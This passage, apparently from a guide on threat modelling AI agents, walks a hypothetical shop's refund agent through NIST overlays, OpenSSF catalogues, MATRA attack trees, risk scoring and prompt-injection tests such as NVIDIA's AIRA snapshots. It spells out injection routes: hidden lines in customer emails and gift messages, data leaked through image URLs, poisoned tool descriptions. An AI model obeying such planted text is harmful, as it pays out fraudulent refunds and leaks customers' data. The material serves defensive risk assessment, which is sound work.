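NIST's project page, last updated on October 20, 2026, lists no draft or final overlay for either kind of agent. It offers a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay from January 2026. The schedule has slipped. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for one use case early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the outline, NIST (2026) aimed to issue drafts of the methodology and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter, which ended in June, but the October page lists neither.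 The volume on agents, which will combine the single-agent and multi-agent cases, is planned last. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, but that date now looks optimistic.

The outline shows what an organisation would receive, because NIST proposes the same format for the whole series. Here is its draft entry on vulnerability scanning, with the work the shop would still have to do.

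| Field | NIST's draft, shortened | What the shop would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Control | RA-05, vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Nothing |
| Moderate baseline | Included | Check that it already does some scanning |
| Stage of the system's life | Continuous | Nothing |
| Assumption | The work can build on existing processes and tools | Name the process, if there is one |
| Parameter: how often to scan | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses | Choose an interval and decide whether a new tool description is a "significant" change |
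| Discussion | Cover the parts peculiar to AI, such as machine-learning libraries | List the agent's own parts |
| Related attacks | Two numbers from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | Look up the attacks and see whether they apply |

The outline works through 11 controls in this way. It adds six of them to the moderate baseline, including threat modelling by developers and the reuse of threat information from similar systems. An organisation could therefore implement the entire moderate baseline without asking its developers for a threat model. None of the 11 entries changes the wording of a requirement, and only the one on scanning suggests a parameter. The rest of the tailoring is explanatory text, which may be useful but leaves an organisation with more decisions than the phrase "fully specified" suggests.

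Some of the explanations would also be wrong for agents. For predictive AI, NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as security software identifies SQL injection. This could work for a model that reads measurements from factory sensors. Using it for the refund agent would repeat the mistake David C warned about, because the hidden line in the kettle email is ordinary English with no system command.

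NIST has made more progress on describing the attacks. On November 9, it released a draft successor to its attack taxonomy, with a new index of attacks on agents, and it is taking comments until December 18 (NIST, 2026). The overlays link controls to the taxonomy's numbered entries, so the agent volume can refer to the attacks in the new index.

The shop might still find the finished overlay hard to use. NIST assumes that organisations already have a risk management process, a security programme and the moderate baseline, though it has asked for comments on the baseline assumption. Two developers at an online shop are unlikely to have all three. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST says organisations can borrow whichever suggestions apply to them. The shop could take the entry on least privilege, which covers AI agents as well as people, and give its agent its own account with access only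 to what it needs. But a vendor that adopted one entry could also claim to "use the NIST overlay", so a customer would have to ask which entries the vendor adopted and with what parameters.

### Catalogues that software can read

NIST plans to release the finished overlays in several data formats so organisations can load them into their own tools. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has gone further with Gemara, a model for storing threats, controls and policies as linked records with identifiers. OpenSSF's *Threats & Controls* says a threat should ideally be tied to a specific factor, such as a capability, a location or an action. If the factor is absent, a team can mark the matching control for exclusion.

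The shop's records might include these:

| Factor | Present? | Threat | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps notes between emails | No | An attacker plants a false refund rule | Check each note before storing it (excluded) |
| An outside supplier writes a tool description | Yes | The description tells the agent to send out addresses | Refuse any description that a developer has not approved |
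| Customers type text into the order database | Yes | A gift message asks for refunds on earlier orders | Allow one email to trigger refunds on only one order |

If a developer later lets the agent save summaries, someone has to change the first "No" to "Yes", unless another program detects the change. Software can then put the control back on the task list. With the shop's written log, a person has to remember which decisions depended on the agent having no memory.

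Catalogues in this form can also inherit from one another. OpenSSF gives the example of the Common Cloud Controls from FINOS, a foundation for open-source work in finance. Their core catalogue contains general threats and controls, which more specific catalogues import. A similar set for agents could have a core catalogue on tools and permissions, a retail catalogue that adds refunds, and a short file in which the shop adds its gift message. The shop could then import improved core entries without retyping them.

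Mistakes would spread the same way. Applying OWASP's question about stored memory wrongly removes cascading hallucination (T5) from the shop's list. If the core catalogue tied T5 to the same factor, software would exclude the threat for every memoryless agent in every catalogue that imported the entry. A person applying OWASP's question might at least read the entry before removing it.

OpenSSF recommends starting with what a technology can do, then identifying threats to those capabilities, and then writing controls. It admits that organisations often write the controls first, from experience, and add threats afterwards to justify them, which can produce the same files as the recommended order.

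### Whether the formality is worth its cost

The clearest benefit of formal rules is that readers can see what is missing. If a target claimed strict conformance to a profile but left out one of its threats, an evaluator would notice. By contrast, OWASP's expense example omits supply chain compromise (T17), and readers can only guess why. Formal rules also make comparison easier. If three vendors followed the same profile, the shop could compare the refund limits they had entered without first checking whether they meant the same thing by "limit".

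Evaluation takes a lot of work. In the process that the Common Criteria Maintenance Board describes, an evaluator assesses the profile, then the security target, then the product. The rules also need upkeep, and the Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2025) corrects and interprets the 2022 standard and its evaluation manual in 263 pages. That standard was the first major revision in five years, which is a long gap for AI agents because builders add tools to them every few weeks.

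Formal rules can also discourage people from thinking beyond the template. Under exact conformance, the shop would have to leave the fraud with the six dented pans out of its security target unless the profile already covered it. The restriction has a sensible purpose, which is to put every conforming product through the same evaluation. But a vendor who had found the fraud could submit the same list of threats as one who had never thought of it. The shop would have to record its discovery in a separate document.

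Written justifications have their own weakness, because it is much easier for an assessor to confirm that a reason was given than that it is true. A team in a hurry could write "handled by the environment" next to ten entries without checking any of them.

Still, a reviewer can test a written reason, even a bad one. For example, a reviewer can question the tracking supplier to check the shop's reason for dropping the threat of poisoned messages between agents, but would have no cause to do so if the shop had deleted the entry without explanation.

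Recording reasons is also the easy part of the formal approach. The shop has dropped five of OWASP's 17 entries, and at ten minutes each it could justify all five omissions in under an hour without hiring an evaluator. It could also adopt the Common Criteria rule on assumptions and reject any that excuse the agent from a threat it is supposed to counter. The shop would then have to remove the line about customers' email addresses from the log and add a real check, such as asking for the order number and delivery postcode before the agent discusses an order.

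## Ranking and testing the threats to one deployment

The shop has kept 12 of OWASP's 17 entries, rewritten them for its own tools and added threats of its own, such as the fraud with the dented pans. Two developers with a week to spare still can't tell from this list where to start, because it doesn't show how much harm each threat would do. That depends on what the agent is used for. If someone floods the refund agent with long emails, a case of resource overload (T4), customers wait until the afternoon for their replies and the shop gets a larger bill from its model supplier. If the agent sorted emergency calls, people could die.

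One entry can also lead to very different harms within a single system. *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, treats the way a risk gets in separately from the harm it causes, because one way in can lead to several harms and the same harm can be reached in several ways. Hidden text in an email might get the refund agent to pay out $180 or to reveal a stranger's address, and the address could also leak through the parcel tracker. The shop therefore needs to rank each complete route, from the way in to the harm, instead of giving "prompt injection" a single rank.

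Systems that follow the same standard can face different threats, depending on their design. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's standard for agents that buy things for people, and scores them separately for five designs. Eight threats reach the "high" band in at least one design. A malicious MCP server, for example, is no threat to a design without MCP servers. If the shopper's agent and the merchant's agent have separate servers, an attacker who controls one can mislead one side of the sale, whereas control of a shared server lets the attacker mislead both.

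Developers who rank risks by instinct tend to think of the product first. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM and had each rank five risks to an agent they had worked on. The developers ranked a risk higher if it threatened the quality of the agent's work, its adoption by users or its compliance with regulations. One developer, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, considered invented answers intolerable because they could cost users a lot of money. Another considered invented tool calls a minor concern because the team's larger models no longer produced them.

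Harm to people outside the company, including loss of privacy, got less attention. If the refund agent sent a stranger's address to another customer, the stranger would suffer more than the shop, so a developer ranking threats by instinct could easily put the leak below a $180 loss. Some developers also ranked a risk lower because it looked easy to fix, although it is usually best to start with serious risks that are easy to fix.

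### Starting from the possible harms

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with the harms and works back to the attacks. It adapts NIST's general risk assessment guide to agents. The team first draws a data flow diagram from the system's design documents, code and settings, then uses it to list the assets, the things that need protection, such as databases, passwords and messaging accounts.

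The team then chooses the people and events that could plausibly harm those assets. A person stays on the list only if they have a credible motive and a way to reach the system. A small online shop can probably leave out foreign intelligence services but should keep dishonest customers. Van hamme and colleagues say a team should always include accidents if the agent can use tools without asking anyone.

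Next, the system's owners rate how badly the business would suffer if each asset lost its confidentiality (an outsider reads it), integrity (someone or something changes it wrongly) or availability (nobody can use it). "Low" means limited damage and a quick recovery, "moderate" means a noticeable loss that takes effort to repair, and "high" means a major loss from which the business recovers slowly or never. Each serious combination of asset and loss becomes an impact scenario, such as "an outsider obtains other customers' addresses from the order database".

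The ratings measure harm to the business, so this step only partly corrects the developers' bias. The shop would rate the leak of addresses high because of privacy law, but it might rate a leak of embarrassing purchases low if it expected no fine. It could add a second rating for harm to customers and use whichever is higher.

### Building the attack trees

An attack tree puts a harm at the top and breaks it down into the steps an attacker would have to take. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) builds such trees for a healthcare assistant and explains three ways to join the branches. An "or" requires any one branch to succeed, an "and" requires all of them, and an "ordered and" requires all of them in sequence. In the paper's simplest example, an attacker who wants patients' records first has to gain control of what the model reads, either as a malicious user or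 by intercepting a connection, and then inject an instruction. The paper attaches each defence to the branch it obstructs, which shows whether one defence would block several attacks.

The trees in MATRA have four levels:

| Level | What it contains | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Impact scenario | The harm | An outsider obtains other customers' addresses |
| Objectives | Everything that must succeed for the harm to occur | Redirect the agent, and get the addresses out of the shop |
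| Techniques | General methods of achieving an objective | Indirect prompt injection |
| Vectors | Concrete routes through this system | The gift message on an order |

The team uses the general catalogues at the third level, after dividing the harm into objectives. It reads catalogues from OWASP, MITRE, NIST and others alongside its own diagram, picks the techniques that could achieve each objective and notes the controls it already has. It then searches its own system for the vectors.

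The shop began with the catalogue and used OWASP's six questions to find which entries applied. Starting from harms instead produces a shorter list, because it leaves out entries that contribute to no listed harm. But if the team forgets an asset, it can miss the threats to that asset, because it consults the catalogue only after listing the harms. For example, it could miss the entry on overwhelming the human reviewer (T10), since few people would think to list the reviewer's attention as an asset. To catch such omissions, the shop can check at the end that each of its 12 entries appears in at least one tree.

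### Calculating the risk

The team makes two judgements about each vector. It compares the attacker's ability with the skill the vector requires, which gives a "capability fit". A customer with little technical skill has a high fit with a vector that requires little skill, a moderate fit with one that requires some, and a low fit with one that requires a lot. The team then estimates how likely the attack is to succeed against the existing controls. This table combines the two into the likelihood of the vector:

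| Capability fit | Success unlikely | Success moderately likely | Success very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

With low, moderate and high counted as 1, 2 and 3, the rule for a whole scenario is:

*Likelihood of the scenario* = the minimum, across its objectives, of the highest vector likelihood within each objective

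*Risk* = *likelihood of the scenario* × *impact*

The highest value counts within an objective because an attacker will choose the easiest route. Across objectives, the lowest value counts because the attacker must achieve all of them, including the hardest. A risk of 9 is "very high", 6 is "high", 3 or 4 is "moderate", 2 is "low" and 1 is "very low".

For accidents, the team estimates how often the mistake would happen, because there is no attacker whose skill it could judge. The vector's likelihood can't exceed that estimate.

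### A customer who wants other customers' data

Van hamme and colleagues try the method on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They imagine a developer who runs an online booking platform alone and uses OpenClaw as an assistant. The agent answers customers' support emails, runs commands on the developer's computer and can query the platform's live database. The developer instructs it through the chat app Telegram. The analysis produces nine impact scenarios, eight of them rated high, so the impact ratings alone would barely distinguish them.

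In one scenario, a customer with little technical skill sends a support email containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them, looks up other customers' personal details and bookings, and sends that data out. The attacker has to both manipulate the model and get the data out of the system.

| Configuration | Manipulating the model | Getting the data out | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
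| Default | High | High | High | 9 |
| Commands run in a sandbox with no network access | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, recipient allow-list and output sanitisation | High | Low | High | 3 |

The sandbox isolates the agent's commands and stops them from sending data over the internet, but the agent's email and chat tools run outside it. The agent can still email the records to the attacker. It can also put them in the web address of an image in its chat reply, and the developer's app will contact that address automatically. The likelihood of the easiest route is still high, so the risk remains at 9.

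The sandbox removes some of the feasible vectors, which leaves fewer for the other controls to block. A developer who looked only at this score might miss that and conclude that the sandbox was useless, so Van hamme and colleagues recommend examining all the feasible vectors as well as the easiest one.

The risk falls to 3 when the developer also limits which addresses the agent can write to and strips its replies of web addresses that contain encoded data. The model is still as easy to manipulate as before, because its job requires it to read customers' emails.

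The allow-list needs care, though, because the attacker is a customer and the agent has to answer customers. If the list contains everyone who writes to support, it includes the attacker. The refund agent's reply tool has the same weakness, which is why the shop needs its check on the content of replies.

The risk score of 3 also depends on how much skill the team thinks the attack takes. In the combination table, the likelihood can fall to low only if this attacker needs at least moderate skill to get the data out. If the team decided that any customer could do it, the same controls would leave the likelihood at moderate and the risk at 6.

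### A mistake with no attacker

The same agent can damage the database without anyone attacking it. Suppose the developer asks it to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that they be unpaid. The platform cancels paid bookings too, tells customers their bookings are gone and starts issuing refunds.

This threat causes harm only if the model writes a wrong command and the command changes the data. Van hamme and colleagues rate the first as moderately likely and the second as highly likely, because the agent has unrestricted access. They multiply the lower likelihood, 2, by an impact of 3 to get a risk of 6. If the developer gives the agent a read-only database account, the model makes as many mistakes as before, but they can't change any bookings. The second likelihood then falls to low, which reduces the risk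 to 3.

The high impact rating comes from deliberate attacks on the database. Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact of accidental corruption as only moderate, but they give each scenario the highest rating from any source. With the moderate rating, the accident's risk score would fall from 4 to 2. The read-only account would still halve the score, but the accident would rank lower against the other scenarios.

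The read-only account also means the agent can't cancel bookings, which the developer asked it to do. Twelve of the developers Lee and colleagues interviewed described similar trade-offs between safety and performance. Van hamme and colleagues offer an alternative for the booking platform, in which a person confirms each change before it becomes permanent. The shop's order search never needs to change an order, so a read-only account would not limit it.

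### A ranking for the refund agent

The shop could score three of its threats as follows, assuming its order search still returns any customer's order. The attacker in each case is a customer with little technical skill.

| Harm | Likelihood of each objective | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent emails other customers' addresses to an attacker | Manipulate the agent: high. Find other people's orders: high. Send the reply: high | High | 9 |
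| A gift message wins refunds on several earlier orders | Manipulate the agent: high. Get the refund tool to pay: moderate, because one email can lead to a refund on only one order | Moderate | 4 |
| A customer claims for dented pans one at a time | Get the refund tool to pay: high, because two payments go through before staff see the claim | Low | 3 |

The leak ranks first, although the shop has put most of its effort into refunds. Restricting the order search to the sender's own orders would make an attack unlikely to succeed. Under the combination table, that gives a moderate likelihood and a risk of 6, which would still put the leak at the top. The risk stays that high, even with the restriction in ordinary code, because the restriction depends on knowing who sent the email, and the shop hasn't yet checked whether a forged sender can get through.

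### How far to trust the scores

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihoods in MATRA come from expert judgement. They have tried the method on one single-agent system and expect that it may need changes for systems with several agents. The trees are also only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues the analyst reads.

Experts given clear instructions can at least agree with one another. Aviv and colleagues had eight people score threats to the payments protocol with a different system, OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Pairs of raters put a threat in the same severity band 92% of the time, though this doesn't show that their scores were correct. The raters also had the same rubric and a fixed architecture for each threat, so two teams starting from their own diagrams might agree less often.

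That system has a peculiarity that could mislead the shop. For attacks known only from demonstrations, and with no controls in place, the score is

0.97 × (*C* + *A*) / 2,

where *C* is a conventional severity score from 0 to 10 and *A* adds up ten features of agents, such as autonomy and tool use, each worth up to one point. Aviv and colleagues give a threat in which an attacker misleads a shopping agent before the user signs for a purchase 8.3 for *C* and 6.5 for *A*, which makes 7.2, or "high". A conventional flaw with the maximum severity of 10 and none of the ten features would get only 4.9, or "medium". If anyone on the internet could download the shop's order database without going through the agent, the shop should fix that first, whatever this formula gives.

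Van hamme and colleagues point out that the minimum rule in MATRA can understate the risk when several moderate paths combine. Suppose an attacker has three independent ways to get data out, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but the rule gives the three together the same rating as one alone.

The rule can also overestimate an attack's chance of success. If an attack must achieve two independent objectives, each with a 50% chance, it succeeds only 25% of the time, but the rule takes the minimum and gives 50%. *ATAG* (2025), a method that draws attacks on agents as graphs, instead multiplies the risk scores along a path, so longer attacks tend to score lower. That makes sense if each step is a separate obstacle. But in the OpenClaw email case, the whole attack runs in a single turn once the model obeys the email, so the later steps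 may be almost certain and the minimum is probably more accurate.

Scores from different methods are not comparable, even when the numbers match. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), which concerns healthcare, gives confusion between two patients' information a 9, based on a "possible" likelihood (3) and a "moderate" impact (3). In MATRA, 9 is the worst possible score. The shop should keep the verbal ratings next to the numbers, especially if it compares its results with a supplier's.

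### Turning threats into tests

Testers can replace some of these judgements with measurements. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "threat snapshot", which describes one moment in an agent's work when an attack could reach the model. It records what the agent is doing, all the text the model would receive, where the attack enters, what the attacker wants and how to score the result from 0 to 1. A language model works only from the text it receives in each call, so a tester can recreate the moment without running the whole agent. A tester can represent a longer attack as a chain of snapshots.

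Bazinska and colleagues suggest testing a particular agent by listing every way in and every attacker objective, then writing a snapshot for each pair that makes sense. The shop might list three ways in (the email, the gift message and the tracker's description) and three objectives (a wrongful refund, a leaked address and an agent that stops answering), for at most nine snapshots.

Other threats don't need a simulated attack. Aviv and colleagues consider code and configuration reviews better suited to supply-chain, cryptographic and record-keeping flaws.

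### The tests of NVIDIA's research assistant

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues used snapshots to test AIRA, a research assistant from the chip company NVIDIA. A user uploads documents and asks a question. AIRA searches the documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary with further searches and writes a report. The steps always come in the same order, so AIRA has much less freedom than the refund agent.

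The team wrote 22 snapshots. In 8 of them, the user asks for something harmful, such as information about making illegal drugs. In the other 14, the request is innocent but the retrieved material contains an attack, such as one that tries to add a phishing link or false figures to the report. The testers wrote 21 attacks for each snapshot and ran each attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. They scored each run at three points (the first summary, the refinement and the final report), which gave 6,930 measurements.

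For the attacks in retrieved material, the testers put the hostile text directly into the search results. They didn't have to create a web page that AIRA's search would find, and they could see which later step stopped an attack. The scores therefore measure how AIRA handles hostile text once it arrives. In MATRA's terms, they can inform the estimate of success against existing controls, but they don't include the chance that the text arrives.

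| Stage | Mean score, harmful requests from the user | Mean score, attacks in retrieved material |
|---|---|---|
| First summary | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Final report | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Attacks in retrieved material lost more than half their effect by the final report. Going by the mean scores, the last two steps cut the risk to 68% of its previous level and then to 65% of that. Ghosh and colleagues describe these as reductions of 68% and 65%, but reductions that large would have left a score of about 0.04.

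The later steps gave no protection against harmful requests from the user. Ghosh and colleagues say these attacks grew stronger, but a rise from 0.42 to 0.44 is too small to be confident of that. A language model did most of the scoring, and on a sample of 99 outputs its scores differed from human scores about a quarter of the time, usually by half a point.

Averages also don't show whether an attack ever worked. Of the 22 snapshots, 19 had at least one success, including some with a very low mean. This matters for any agent that strangers can contact repeatedly. If an attack works 2% of the time and someone sends it 50 times, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

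### What the tests changed

Before the tests, Ghosh and colleagues sorted risks by impact, rating most harmful content and prompt injection low, memory poisoning medium and the compromise of company data high. In the tests, harmful content and data compromise had the highest lasting scores, with harmful content at around 0.6 at all three points, while memory poisoning scored low. The tests measured attack success rather than impact, so they don't show that the original ratings were wrong. But they do affect which risks to address first, because a low-impact attack that usually succeeds may deserve attention before a medium-impact one that rarely does.

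The low score for memory poisoning wouldn't reassure a builder whose agent has a long-term memory. The snapshots in that category tested whether false statements in retrieved material got into a report, not whether a planted note would affect the agent's behaviour weeks later.

The results did contradict some expectations about the model. Its training to refuse harmful requests gave poor protection once it was working inside AIRA. Ghosh and colleagues had also expected a strong reasoning model to resist adding links unrelated to the report, but it often added them.

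They then used the results to decide where to put defences. For four snapshots of attacks meant to add unrelated links or phrases, they told the model in the final step to leave such material out. The mean score fell by about half, but each attack still fully succeeded at least once. In a separate experiment with 2,200 harmful requests, they added rules to the prompts and a small second model that screened the text. The share of successful attacks fell from 24.0% to 3.7%, or about 80 successes.

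None of these figures applies to the refund agent. AIRA's tools can only search, so the tests provide almost no evidence about tool misuse, the shop's main concern. They also left out accidents and attacks spread over several messages.

### Testing the gift message

The shop can still use the method. Its developers could make a copy of the refund agent with invented customers and a payment tool that moves no money. They would put a request for refunds on earlier orders into a gift message, send an ordinary email about a late parcel, and record whether the model requests the extra refunds and whether the refund tool pays them.

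Suppose that in 100 runs the model requests the extra refunds 30 times and the tool refuses every time. By measuring both requests and payments, the developers can see that the refund tool's limits prevented the payments. If they had measured only payments, they might have concluded that the model could resist the attack and that the limits were unnecessary. They can also replace two guesses in the attack tree with measured rates, one for manipulating the agent and one for getting it to pay.

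A small test in which every attack fails is only weak evidence that the deployment is safe. An attack that fails in 20 independent runs could still have a true success rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A determined customer will also try wording that the developers never thought of.

The shop should include honest claims in the same test, because an agent that refused every refund would get a perfect security score. It can send 100 honest claims before and after adding a control and count how many the agent pays correctly each time. Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure whether the added instructions made AIRA's reports less useful.

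The developers should repeat the tests whenever the shop changes its model. Bazinska and colleagues used snapshots to compare 34 models and found that better reasoning made them more secure but larger models were no safer than small ones. A new model could therefore write better emails but be easier to fool, in which case the shop would have to raise the likelihoods in its trees.

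## What the catalogues miss, and how they are updated

Developers can test only for threats that somebody has already written down. The shop's developers could run the gift-message attack 100 times and still lose money to a fraud that no catalogue describes and nobody on the team has imagined. Before relying on a catalogue, they would want to know how much it leaves out and how quickly its publisher adds missing threats.

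### Coverage and precision

Two fractions describe how well a catalogue fits a particular system:

*Coverage* = relevant threats the catalogue names / all relevant threats

*Precision* = relevant threats the catalogue names / all threats the catalogue names

With low coverage, a team overlooks threats. With low precision, it wastes time on entries that don't apply.

Precision is easier to calculate because the team can read every entry and judge whether it applies. The shop kept 12 of OWASP's 17 entries, so the list's precision for the refund agent is 12/17, or 71%, though some of the shop's judgements may be wrong.

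Nobody can calculate coverage exactly, because "all relevant threats" includes the ones nobody has thought of. The shop has found four threats that are not in any of the 17 entries: the fraud with the dented pans, an email that promises money before staff approve it, an approval request that gets lost, and two runs of the agent that refund the same order at once. Together with the 12 threats the list does cover, that makes 16 known threats, so OWASP's list covers 12/16, or 75%. This is an upper limit, because the figure falls whenever the shop discovers another threat outside the list.

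The result also depends on how finely the team divides threats. If the shop split tool misuse into three threats (the hidden line in an email, the gift message and the leak through a reply), the unchanged OWASP list would name 14 of 18, or 78%.

The team can estimate how many threats are still missing with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one developer finds 20 threats and another, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first list. The second developer found half of the first one's threats, so a reasonable guess is that the 15 are half of all the threats there are. In general,

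*estimated total* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the overlap. Here the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The developers have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. The estimate will be too low if both developers started from OWASP's guide, because they will share more threats than they would have by chance. It will also be too low if some threats are hard for anyone to think of, and those are the ones the shop most needs to know about.

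### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

No one knows every threat, so researchers who compare catalogues have to choose a list of threats to measure them against. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems with several agents. The frameworks range from attack catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS to general policies on responsible AI. A framework gets 1 for minimal guidance on a threat, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance and 3 for a direct and specific measure. The paper counts a threat as covered if the score is at least 2.

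| Framework | At least moderate guidance | Direct and specific guidance |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic security work | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services researchers | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| US Government Accountability Office framework | 40.9% | 0% |

OWASP ranks first on both measures, but it gives direct and specific guidance for only 28 of the 193 threats. Its score also covers five documents together, including the Top 10 and guidance on controls, so a team using only the 17 entries should expect less.

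The last row shows how little a score of 2 can mean. The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, published its framework in 2021, before anyone was deploying agents of this kind. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it contains no specific technical controls. It still "covers" 79 of the 193 threats, because general duties such as record-keeping and supervision have some bearing on them. The right-hand column, where ATLAS moves from fourth place to second, is more useful to a developer deciding what to build.

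Averaged across all 16 frameworks, the weakest category is non-determinism, at 1.23 out of 3. It covers problems that arise because a model can respond differently to the same input. At the shop, two customers might send identical photos of a kettle, and only one might get a refund. Most of the frameworks assume that a system behaves the same way each time. The next weakest categories are data leakage, at 1.34, and the exploitation of trust between agents, at 1.37. Even the highest average, for memory poisoning, is only 1.58.

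Although the average for data leakage is low, ATLAS and MCP-38 both have entries for the leak that most worries the shop, in which an agent sends out private data through a tool. Many of the gaps that Nguyen and colleagues identify involve more obscure leaks, such as those through the memory of graphics chips or the timing of a model's responses. The shop could do little about either because it rents its model.

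For five of the threats, no framework scores above 1, but these gaps are less serious than they sound. Three involve two specialised planning methods that the refund agent doesn't use. The fourth is the exploitation of efforts to save computing resources. The fifth, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a catch-all category, so specific guidance on it would be hard to give.

### Where the 193 threats came from

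Nguyen and colleagues assembled an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems, then prompted a language model to look for threats in each component and way of working it described. The model produced about 1,700 candidates, which an expert with a professional certificate from NVIDIA checked for accuracy and relevance. The final list groups the threats into 193 main items.

The denominator is therefore another catalogue, with its own gaps and biases. The source material focuses heavily on NVIDIA's products, and so do the threats, some of which concern how NVIDIA's software divides up a graphics chip. One scenario describes customer-service agents that keep passing the same customers back and forth, at an invented cost of $1.84 million a year. That would be a problem for a company, but it is inefficiency rather than an attack, so a security catalogue could reasonably leave it out.

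The method also puts some frameworks at a disadvantage. The prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single models, partly to avoid repeating NIST's publications. Nguyen and colleagues then scored NIST's risk management framework, one of the publications they had named, against the resulting list of threats. Because the list was designed to avoid what NIST had already covered, it is a poor test of the framework's coverage.

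Each of the 193 items counts equally, whatever harm it could do. A framework that dealt perfectly with the 7 injection items and nothing else would score under 4%, while one that did the same for the 34 non-determinism items would score almost 18%. The first would be far more useful for the refund agent.

The scores are hard to check because Nguyen and colleagues don't say who assigned them or whether a second person repeated any of the scoring. They also describe ATLAS as of its spring 2025 release. MITRE added its first group of techniques for agents that September, so the ATLAS score was out of date when the comparison appeared.

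According to the abstract, one of the main findings is that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category. This contradicts the overall results if "coverage" means the same thing in both. OWASP's overall coverage of 65.3% is an average of its coverage in the nine categories, weighted by their size, so it must cover at least 65.3% of at least one category.

The abstract by Nguyen and colleagues seems to have turned a claim about most frameworks into one about most threats. A chart caption suggests they meant that no category's average score across all the frameworks reaches 1.6, the level at which "a majority of frameworks provide meaningful coverage".

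Even the claim in the caption doesn't follow from the averages. If *c* is the share of scores that are at least 2, and *d* is the share that are 3, then

*average score* = 1 + *c* + *d*.

For OWASP, this gives 1 + 0.653 + 0.145 = 1.798, which matches the published average. An average of 1.6 doesn't show whether most scores are at least 2, because it could mean that 60% are 2 and none are 3, or that 30% are 3 and none are 2. Most of the scores for memory poisoning, which averages 1.58, might already be at least 2.

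These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but the contrast between general and specific guidance is probably real. The contrast is large for every framework near the top, and it fits the vague wording of many of OWASP's controls.

The list is also a good source of ideas, including some that apply to a single agent. In one of its threats, the system approves a request automatically if nobody answers in time, so an attacker submits the request on a Friday evening. The shop should ensure that an unanswered request for a $450 refund stays unpaid. In another threat, an attacker edits a settings file and raises the limit for refunds without approval from $500 to $50,000. Anyone who can edit the file containing the shop's own $200 limit could raise it the same way. None of OWASP's 17 entries mentions either threat. Adding both to the shop's list raises the number of known threats to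 18 and lowers OWASP's coverage from 75% to 67%.

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) looks for threats missing from a single OWASP guide. One is that an agent reading messages from several others with different roles may confuse their contexts. For example, an agent that verifies the others' work might read a shared message board and mix up their conversations.

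A catalogue that lists controls without their side effects will also miss the threats those controls create. To stop agents from coordinating secretly, for example, a builder can have software reword the messages between them, but the rewording can lose part of the meaning. Suppose the shop used one agent to read mail and another to pay refunds. A message that a customer "wants a refund only if you can't send a replacement" might reach the second agent as "wants a refund". Similarly, when the shop removed its agent's memory, it made the fraud with the dented pans easier.

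### How OWASP revises its lists

In December 2025, OWASP added two entries to its agent guide, protocol abuse (T16) and supply chain compromise (T17). Both apply to the refund agent because of its parcel tracker. The shop would have kept 10 of the original 15 entries, so the revision raised the list's precision for the shop from 67% (10 of 15) to 71% (12 of 17) and its coverage of the 18 known threats from 56% to 67%.

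As a general list grows, it becomes more complete for its readers as a group but less precise for many of them individually. If OWASP added an entry on confusion between contexts, for example, the list would cover more of the threats to a company with ten cooperating agents, but a shop that doesn't face this threat would have one more entry to read and reject.

OWASP didn't carry the additions through the rest of the guide, and two of the three worked examples still lack them. A summary table assigns T16 to the playbooks on tools and identity, but neither playbook lists it among its threats. Version 1.1 also refers readers to the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, although NIST had released a 2025 edition. The guide has no list of changes, so a team that adapted the first version has to compare the two to find out what is new.

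The 2026 edition of OWASP's separate Top 10 for language-model applications was the first to base part of its ranking on recorded incidents, according to *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* (Constantin, 2026). The 6,639 incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, and practitioners' views counted for the rest. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth.

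Expert ratings can still outweigh incident data under these weights. Suppose OWASP scored each risk from 0 to 10 on both measures and took a weighted average. A risk with 10 for incidents and 4 from the experts would get 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5. One with 2 for incidents and 7 from the experts would get 5.75 and rank higher, so the new order does not rank risks by how often they cause incidents.

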